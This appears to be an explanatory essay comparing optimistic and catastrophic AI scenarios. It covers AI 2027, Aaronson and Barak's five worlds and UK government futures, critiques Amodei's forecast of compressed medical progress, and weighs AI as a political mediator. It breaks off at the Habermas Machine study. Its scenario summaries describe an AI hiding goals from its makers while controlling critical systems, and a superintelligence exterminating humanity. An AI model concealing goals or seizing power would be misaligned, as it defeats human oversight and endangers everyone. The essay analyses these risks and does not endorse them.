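# Best-case and worst-case scenarios for advanced AI, and why good futures are hard to describe credibly

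## What best case and worst case mean, and what makes a scenario credible

Best-case and worst-case scenarios for advanced AI describe how the technology could turn out if nearly everything went right or nearly everything went wrong. A scenario here means any described course of events, whether its author offers it as a forecast, a recommendation or an illustration. Academics, forecasting groups, government offices and heads of AI companies have all written them, and their outcomes range from the end of most disease to the death of everyone.

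Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes one of the more detailed optimistic scenarios in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He guesses that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress. He hopes that today's children will grow up to hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or smallpox.

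Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the dark one, AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. This produces superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. By mid-2030 the AI has killed all humans to make room for more solar panels and datacentres, as the Irish Examiner recounted in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026).

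The technology in these two pictures differs much less than the endings do. Amodei has written about both. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats his definition of powerful AI and then goes through the ways it could end badly, including extermination. The ending depends a good deal on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. A system without it is misaligned. But alignment alone doesn't ensure a good ending, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help a dictator seize power, a danger Amodei also lists.

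Worst-case outcomes are usually called existential catastrophes. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Humans might survive but lose real influence over their society or their future, which is called disempowerment. Or a regime or a set of values might become practically impossible to change, which is called lock-in. The best case can be called a utopia, if the word means only a future that is possible and far better than the present, though not necessarily perfect.

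### Four questions to ask of any scenario

Arguments about best-case and worst-case scenarios often confuse four questions: whether the outcome is physically and socially possible, how likely it is, whether people would want it, and whether people believe the person describing it. Answering one does little to answer the others, and all four apply to both kinds of scenario.

Whether a future is possible depends on both physical and social limits. Much of Amodei's essay concerns bottlenecks, the steps that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the others become. Cells take days or weeks to grow and animal experiments take months, and Amodei expects such limits to hold back even a "country of geniuses" at first. The paperwork around clinical trials is a social bottleneck, which governments could remove. A future can be physically possible and still be socially doubtful. An example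 is Augmented Growth, a scenario in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for policymakers. In it, engineers have made AI mostly safe and allied countries have agreed on standards, but nobody can confirm that every country follows them.

Much scenario writing doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science places likelihood outside the scope of its work. Amodei writes that nothing in his essay on risks should "communicate certainty or even likelihood". Readers tend to supply their own probability, usually based on how vivid the story is, and then argue with the author as if the author had given it.

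People can also want an outcome without believing the person who promises it. Hardly anyone opposes a cure for cancer, yet Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Amodei conceding in August 2026 that the promise of one from AI had become a cliché that most people think deceptive. Distrust of a company is a fair reason to discount what it claims without proof, but the claim could still be true. People also discount some warnings because of who gives them and how. Amodei complains that some who warned of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and so invited a backlash.

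### Forecasts, recommendations and illustrations

*AI 2027* is a forecast. Its authors aim for predictive accuracy and say it is not "a recommendation or exhortation". The same group, the AI Futures Project, later wrote a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as what should happen, not what will, though it thinks the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". *AI Scenarios 2030* is an illustration of five futures, which its authors say are not predictions. They want officials to test policies against each future and see where the policies fail.

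Which objections are fair depends on these differences. "That will not happen" is a serious objection to *AI 2027*. It is a weaker objection to *AI 2040*, because a plan that governments will probably ignore may still be the right plan. A better objection would be that governments could not carry it out, or that it would do harm if they did. "That will not happen" mostly does not apply to the five British futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on strategy for existential risks, justifies this approach by arguing that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about it, so a strategist should check how a plan fares across several plausible futures.

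*Machines of Loving Grace* is a conditional forecast and does not fit neatly into any of the three. Amodei calls its contents "my predictions", but he assumes that powerful AI arrives reasonably soon and that everything goes right. Someone could accept every medical claim in it and still think the future it describes is unlikely, because those conditions might not be met.

### What detail costs and what it buys

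A detailed story is less probable than a vague one. For a story to come true, every step in it must come true, and the probability of that is a product:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If ten steps are independent and each has a 90% chance, the whole story has about a 35% chance (0.9^10). With twenty steps, it has about a 12% chance. Real steps are rarely independent. If AI research becomes automatic, several later events in *AI 2027* become more likely, so each of them lowers the story's overall probability by less. But adding a step can never make the whole story more likely. People often judge otherwise because a chain of specific events feels more real than a bare claim. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

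Even the scenario a forecaster considers most likely can be improbable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that while the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, which he thought it was equally likely to come before or after, slipped from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027, partly because that was still his single most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. For example, if a forecaster gave 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 would be the most likely year, but the forecaster would still see an 85% chance that the explosion won't happen then.

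An outcome can be fairly likely even when each story about how it happens is unlikely. Suppose twenty stories end the same way, no two of them can both come true, and each has a 2% chance. The ending then has a 40% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, made this kind of argument in a comment on *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. The post describes an AI that wipes out humanity in pursuit of one odd goal, such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that the AI need not have a single goal. It could have thousands of desires, and the result would be the same if some of them used up everything within reach and none of them called for living humans. Barak answered that assuming a thousand such goals is much the same as assuming one. He doubted that an AI would have any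 goal so strong, given that humans have learned to conserve resources and other species. The two disagree about how wide a range of scenarios would end in human extinction, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps in any one scenario cannot settle that.

Amodei's position is somewhere between them. He thinks that people who do not build AI systems underrate how often "clean-sounding stories" about AI behaviour turn out wrong. But he thinks nobody needs one narrow story to worry, because powerful systems that are hard to control could go wrong in many ways.

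The main reason to write a scenario out in detail is that vagueness hides mistakes. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that many policy proposals fail once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A writer who assumes that governments will cooperate, for example, has to decide who moves first and what the other side can check. Detail also gives critics specific claims to hold an author to, which a prediction that AI will "change everything" does not. Because *AI 2027* put dates on its claims, its authors had to acknowledge in January 2026 that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. The forecast they published then gave 2034 for superintelligence.

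### The ground between the extremes

Aaronson and Barak wrote their post in 2023, a few months into the public excitement over chatbots. They took its form from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo that described five possible worlds for the theory of computation. Impagliazzo's worlds matched mathematical conjectures, exactly one of which holds, whereas Aaronson and Barak's worlds can mix, and humanity could move from one to another. Aaronson and Barak didn't assign probabilities to their worlds.

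Three of the five worlds lie between utopia and extinction. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but disappointing. In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution did, remains a tool, and does far more good than harm. AI-Dystopia has nearly the same technology as Futurama, but it brings mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite. It also removes an old check on tyrants, which is that human subordinates can refuse orders. The other two worlds contain AI that improves itself without needing people. In Singularia it treats humans as a benevolent god might, and in Paperclipalypse it kills them.

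The British exercise fills in that middle. Its authors scored each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
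| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scale is relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. That is considerably more progress than most people in 2023 would have meant by a fizzle.

None of the five scenarios is good throughout. Augmented Growth comes nearest, with an economic boom and better public services, but many of its workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails. Take-Off is the strangest because it combines most of the best case with most of the worst. Decades of scientific progress happen in a few years, while the leading AI system, which already controls critical systems, hides goals it picked up in training. The scenario presents catastrophe only as a possibility in the years up to 2040. The authors also left out any UK government response,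 and note that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

Neither set of scenarios carries probabilities, so neither can show whether the world will probably end up in the middle. There is a reasonable argument that it will, because both extremes need several uncertain things to go the same way, which rarely happens. But the middle may only be a stage on the way to an extreme, so anyone who predicts it should say how long they expect it to last. The British scenarios stop at 2030, and the notes on what might follow Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both mention sudden breakthroughs. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In its Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls until one company bets on a last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, people get cheap, useful tools and time to adapt to them. If it succeeds,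 rivals copy the method, somebody strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

"Best" and "worst" also depend on who is judging. Aaronson and Barak note that the same future might be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a story of billions leaving poverty or of persistent inequality. Isaac Grosof, a reader of their post, rejected the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse. He cared whether the future held beings with interesting and joyful lives, not whether those beings were human. Human extinction is plainly the worst case for most people, but not automatically for anyone who shares Grosof's view.

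People also rank scenarios differently for more ordinary reasons, such as who profits. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all of the market, and most of the profits from AI leave Britain. An official in London and a shareholder in California could agree on every fact about that world and still rank it differently. The Government Office for Science tells readers to ask which scenario is best for the UK, and then whether people elsewhere would prefer a different one.

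## Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade

The argument over the medical part of *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about speed. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That period begins when powerful AI arrives, which in October 2024 he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer.

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Each copy thinks and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work on separate problems or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

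Amodei's forecast is about what AI more powerful than today's would do, not what present AI does for drug companies. That makes it hard to refute, since a defender can always blame a disappointing result on AI that isn't yet powerful enough. But much of the argument concerns laboratories, patients and regulators, which can be studied now.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, which he thinks ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the view that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that even better-than-human intelligence would add little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias with raising this second view as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it.

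To find a position between the two, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? The economics blog Marginal Revolution chose this passage to quote in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He lists five things that can hold a project back however clever the people or machines working on it are:

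- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and more intelligence would not supply the measurements.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
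- Human constraints. These include laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and every bit that a computer erases costs some minimum of energy.

Physical laws are permanent, but Amodei expects the other limits on AI to be strict at first and then loosen. Given time, an intelligent system might invent a cell experiment that replaces an animal one, or help a government simplify its trial rules. He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI, which in 2024 he thought would probably happen but would matter less than people imagine, because limits outside AI would then hold back progress.

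### The argument from biology

Amodei bases his forecast for medicine on his estimate that biology gets about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a disease.

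He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The figure of 50 to 100 years comes from assuming ten discoveries a year, instead of one, for five to ten years.

He gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent holds biology back. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realized for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, so money alone doesn't explain them. And many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

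Some of these points, though reasonable, are weaker than they look. "One a year" and "more than half" are Amodei's own estimates, not measurements. A scientist who makes several great discoveries may be unusually able, but an early success also brings money, students and equipment. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity partly because of hindsight. A researcher in the 1980s had many odd facts about bacteria to choose from and would have needed experiments to learn which mattered. A better mind would have chosen better, but it isn't obvious that it would have saved most of the 25 years.

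Amodei reports a different objection from many biologists, that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or make it better. He replies that they are imagining a tool for data analysis, whereas he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring. That is a good answer to the claim that AI can't produce data, but it doesn't show that the data would arrive any sooner. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program he offers as a proof of principle, learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

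### What faster thinking buys

Suppose AI makes all the thinking in a project 100 times faster, but a share f of the project's original length consists of waiting that nobody can shorten. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/100)

If waiting takes up 20% of a ten-year project (f = 20%), the two years of waiting remain and the eight years of thinking shrink to about a month. The project then takes 2.08 years, a speed-up of about 4.8. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to 5. A tenfold speed-up requires f to be below about 9%, and if half of the project is waiting, the speed-up is only about 2. In biology, f is probably well above 9%, because experiments often involve waiting for cells to grow.

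Amodei replies that the number of discoveries made each year can rise even if each discovery takes as long as before. Similarly, a medical school that takes in ten times as many students will produce ten times as many doctors a year, even though each degree takes just as long. He accepts that experiments have a delay that can't be removed, but thinks that "massive parallelism may be possible on top of that". He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time.

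The reply works better for ten years than for five. The table shows how many discoveries would arrive after five and ten years if AI started ten major projects a year where people used to start one. It covers ten-year projects with different amounts of waiting and excludes any that were already under way.

| Share of waiting (f) | Length of each project with AI | Discoveries after 5 years | Discoveries after 10 years |
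|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.08 years | about 29 | about 79 |
| 50% | 5.05 years | 0 | about 50 |
| 80% | 8.02 years | 0 | about 20 |

With a moderate amount of waiting, a decade of AI produces 50 to 100 years' worth of discoveries, but five years doesn't produce 50 years' worth in any row. More projects would help, but each one needs laboratory space, animals and eventually patients, and copying an AI biologist a million times doesn't supply those.

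Parallel work also doesn't help with discoveries that depend on earlier ones. A century has room for ten ten-year projects in a row, but a decade has room for only four that last 2.08 years each. AI could therefore make as many discoveries in a decade as a century would have produced, and still leave medicine well short of where a century of discoveries building on one another would have taken it. How much this matters depends on whether Amodei is right that most major discoveries are independent.

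### The predictions

Amodei says that his list of what a compressed century would contain follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. For health it runs as follows:

| Area | Prediction | What may hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains in hospitals |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Rare, difficult cancers |
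| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a descendant of CRISPR cures most of the rest | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Diabetes, obesity, heart and autoimmune disease | Much better treatment | Little, since he thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Control over the body | People choose their weight, appearance and fertility | Unequal access |
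| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Proof, which may take longer than the decade |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy |

Amodei bases his mental health predictions on four lines of research: new drugs and genetics, instruments that read and alter many neurons at once, ideas about learning that neuroscience can take from AI, and better therapy, including an AI coach. He expects the results to also help healthy people who are anxious, drowsy or quick to anger, and thinks moments of joy or inspiration could fill more of an ordinary life. He used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons, but admits that he is no expert in psychiatry. He leaves out mind uploading, or copying a brain into software, because he thinks it is almost certainly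 possible in principle but probably won't happen within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers.

Some of these predictions would require more than a century of progress, even on his own numbers. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades and infers that humans are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, cancer death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years. The 95% fall he predicts would take about 148 years.

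The lifespan prediction extends a trend as well. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would bring it to 150. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing children's deaths, which brought the average closer to an age that some people already reached. The second would require people to live longer than anyone ever has. Amodei grants that the methods would differ but trusts the trend anyway. He also has some direct evidence, since drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks the field most needs a reliable measure of ageing, one that stays accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve its readings. Without one, researchers testing a drug against ageing would have to wait for their subjects to grow old.

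He is less confident about poverty, because the economy depends more on people and institutions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Some would be easy to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, or genetic changes that wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. He also hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming and cheaper ways to limit climate change.

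Amodei's "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Growth of 20% a year multiplies income by 6.2 in ten years, which gives $12,400, roughly China's level. Five years of growth gives only about $5,000, so the shorter period is again too short.

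Nobody knows how much an AI could improve economic decisions. Amodei doubts that one could plan a whole economy from the centre. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who read a draft, told him that firms such as Walmart and Uber may already understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei also lists obstacles to carrying out good decisions, including corruption, governments that may not want AI's advice, and people who refuse the new treatments. He promises even less about peace and democracy, because he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour them.

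Amodei expects people to stay useful at work for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and expands to fill the worker's time. Even if AI becomes better at everything, people may keep the tasks where it is relatively expensive. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that this no longer holds. He suggests a universal basic income as a small part of the answer, or an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to humans. He says nobody has yet envisioned the answer well. He worries less about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from other people rather than paid work.

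### Clinical trials

Most outsiders expect the forecast to fail at clinical trials. Amodei blames some of the delay in trials on bureaucracy but more of it on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so only a large trial can show whether it is worth taking. To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs about four times as many patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If a really good drug takes about a year from start to finish and researchers need a few tries, 5 to 10 years is enough time.

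A drug with a stronger effect can be tested on fewer patients, but the trial isn't always shorter. Generate Biomedicines (2026), a company that engineers proteins with AI, has an asthma antibody in two large late-stage trials that mainly measure how many attacks patients have over 52 weeks. More intelligent AI can't shorten that year of observation. Trials of drugs to prevent Alzheimer's take far longer because the patients start out healthy. Amodei's predictions for infections and many cancers are therefore more believable within a decade than those for dementia and ageing.

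According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the pharmaceutical industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that enter them, a share that has changed little in decades. At that rate, producing ten times as many medicines would require ten times as many trials, or about $1.4 trillion a year at present costs. It would be cheaper to raise the share of drugs that succeed in trials.

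### AI-designed drugs so far

AI seems to have sped up the early stages of drug research. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which AI chose both the target in the body and the molecule for a drug to treat a lung-scarring disease. Getting from target to drug candidate took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. The first trial to test whether the drug helped patients had promising results. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost 62.3. But the trial split 71 patients between four groups, so only about 18 people took that dose. Singh concludes that AI has not solved the problem of drugs failing in trials. As of February 2026, American regulators had not approved any drug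 discovered by AI.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, may be the first. More than half the patients in two late-stage studies had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies*. It then beat an existing pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). American regulators expect to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

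This is a real success, but not the kind that would support Amodei's argument. Sotyktu, which regulators approved in 2022, acts on the same protein, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. Biologists already knew that blocking the protein treats psoriasis, and AI helped find a better molecule to block it. A century of progress would require new tools and new knowledge of disease, and the lung drug is closer to that.

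Success rates may be starting to improve. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from biotech companies built around AI get through the middle stage of trials, compared with 29% across the industry, but it warns that the data are limited. If success rates at the other stages stayed the same, the overall approval rate would rise from 12% to about 19%. An increase of about half would be welcome, but it is far short of tenfold. Some of the improvement may also come from choosing well-understood targets, as with zasocitinib.

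Company announcements should be read more cautiously. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the lung drug, reported that tumours shrank in 40% of mesothelioma patients on the highest dose of another AI-designed drug, which was two patients out of five. Across the higher doses combined, tumours shrank in four of 22 patients. Companies can also raise large sums before any human trials. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of the laboratory that built AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people or saying which drugs it is working on, as BioSpace reports in *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*.

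Most of the money still goes into designing molecules, not into the trials that slow drug development down. KSL describes companies trying to change this by simulating trials on virtual patients in a month or less. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave journalists its predictions for several trials before the results came out and has been right on five of six. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is not yet impressive. But if such simulations prove reliable, drug companies could drop bad candidates before spending years on them. That would do more to bring about the progress Amodei forecasts than another fast way to design molecules would.

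### Mathematics, an enzyme and software

Mathematics gives some idea of what AI can do in a field with almost no experiments to wait for. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so people will have to check them at human speed. The episode supports Amodei's claim that AI can greatly raise output in a field where most of the work is thinking, but it is little evidence about other fields.

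A biological example from September 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, had helped to discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, people had already done much of the slow work in the laboratory. Even if Claude deserves most of the credit, one discovery can't show that the rate of discovery has changed.

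Software is a useful comparison because it needs no animals or patients. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If activity is a fair measure of speed, coding became 2.8 times faster but output grew only 1.3 times. By the formula above, this implies that about 64% of the work of producing a release lies outside the part that AI made faster. The estimate is rough, since more activity isn't the same as faster work. Still, given how large the share is in software, it would be surprising if the share in medicine were below 9%.

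Current evidence therefore fits the general picture in Amodei's essay, in which AI speeds up scientific thinking first while other limits slow overall progress. It gives much less support to his numbers. A tenfold rise in major discoveries would require AI to create new tools for biology at a rate nobody has yet seen, and the resulting drugs would then have to get through trials that AI has barely begun to change.

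### Amodei's interests and his later essays

Amodei stands to profit if people believe his forecast. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he is seeking a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic in the largest share offering in history. Anthropic also works directly on medicine, including a collaboration with Generate Biomedicines. Amodei has other motives too. He began his career as a biologist, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. None of this makes the forecast true or false, but several of its key numbers are his own guesses, and readers can reasonably give less weight to guesses from someone who stands to profit.

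Amodei's later essays have kept to the same medical timetable. In 2024 he wrote that on an aggressive timeline the whole list could come true in 7 to 12 years, which meant 2031 to 2036. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away and that there was a very strong chance of it arriving within the next few years. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which again means 2031 to 2036. The September statement leaves out the condition that powerful AI must arrive first, so a reader who sees only that sentence will think it a bolder claim than the original.

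Amodei has changed his mind about how quickly AI itself advances. In his January essay, he asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in one country around 2027, thinking ten times as fast as humans, and asks what a national security adviser should fear from them. By September, he thought AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, an effect that in 2024 he had expected to matter less than people imagine. He now wants companies to slow down, first by letting in independent evaluators, then by agreeing on limits within democracies, and finally through international agreements. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

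Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay is marketing ahead of the share offering, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. Quartz had already called the January essay a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of AI's benefits. Instead, he offers to have Anthropic wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly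 any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

That complaint is fair for the recent essays, which restate the benefits in a few lines, but less so for *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argues for them. The benefits matter more to Amodei's argument now than they did in 2024, because they have become one of his reasons for refusing to stop. The strength of that reason depends on how much waiting would set medicine back. Delaying more capable AI by a year or two would postpone some cures, and people would die as a result. But laboratories could keep using existing models, and the delay would not slow drugs already in trials.

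## AI as a mediator in political and social deadlocks

In politics, the obstacle to progress is usually other people, rather than slow experiments and trials as in medicine. Some technologists hope that AI could settle disputes that people have failed to settle, by acting as a neutral expert, a patient go-between or a tireless negotiator. Whether AI could do this depends on why a dispute is stuck.

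Deadlocks have three main causes. The sides may disagree about facts, such as whether a new dam would dry up a river downstream. They may agree about the facts but not trust each other's promises, as when rebels refuse to disarm because they expect the government to arrest them afterwards. Or they may want incompatible things, as many people on opposite sides of the abortion debate do. AI could help a lot with the first cause, less with the second and very little with the third.

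### A bargaining example

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split of the prize that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

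But if A believes its chance is 0.85, it will demand at least 75. B will still concede no more than 70, so no deal exists. In general, a deal exists only if:

100 × (A's estimate of its chance − B's estimate of A's chance) ≤ A's cost + B's cost

The costs here add up to 20, so A can be up to 20 percentage points more optimistic about its chances than B is before bargaining fails. The table shows this dispute and two others that start from the same numbers.

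| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Deals that beat fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put A's chance at 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| A puts its own chance at 0.85 | 75 | 70 | None |
| A grows stronger, and next year both put its chance at 0.9 | 80 | 100 | 80 to 100 |
| B counts any concession as an extra loss of 25 | 50 | 45 | None |

In the second case, a forecast that both sides trust would restore a range of deals they both prefer to fighting. If the forecast is 0.6, A lowers its demand and the range is again 50 to 70. If A was right, perhaps because it has a secret weapon, B learns that it should concede up to 95. Either way, the sides would no longer have a reason to fight, though they would still have to argue over where in the range to settle.

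The sides can't simply tell each other the truth, because each can gain by lying. If A convinces B that A's chance is 0.8, B will concede up to 90. B knows this and discounts whatever A claims, even when A is honest. An AI mediator might get round the problem by examining both sides' secrets and publishing only the probability. Both sides would have to believe that it leaked nothing and favoured neither. Even the probability reveals some information, since B can infer from a surprisingly high number that A is hiding something.

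In the third case, the sides agree about every number and may still fight. B can get 30 by fighting today. If it waits, A will be strong enough to reopen any deal, and B will end up with 20 at most. A could promise never to use its new strength, but B has no reason to believe that. Fearon treats this inability to make a binding promise as the other main reason why rational states go to war. A shared forecast doesn't help and could do harm, because B would learn from it that its position is about to get worse. AI could help to monitor an agreement and catch cheating early, but somebody would still have to punish the cheater.

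AI may itself cause such a shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to rivalry over AI and argues that both mechanisms, especially the lack of binding promises, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Any deal between America and China to slow AI down, such as the one imagined in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would face the same difficulty.

The fourth case is a conflict of values. B thinks that giving way at all would be a betrayal, and no forecast changes that. Fearon considered the related problem of a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, but found it a less convincing explanation of war because the sides can trade other things or draw lots. In theory he is right, since a lottery that gave A the site with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than fighting. But few believers would accept a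 lottery for a holy site. A mediator could still help where two sides merely care most about different things, by finding a trade that neither had noticed.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of AI mediation. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments.

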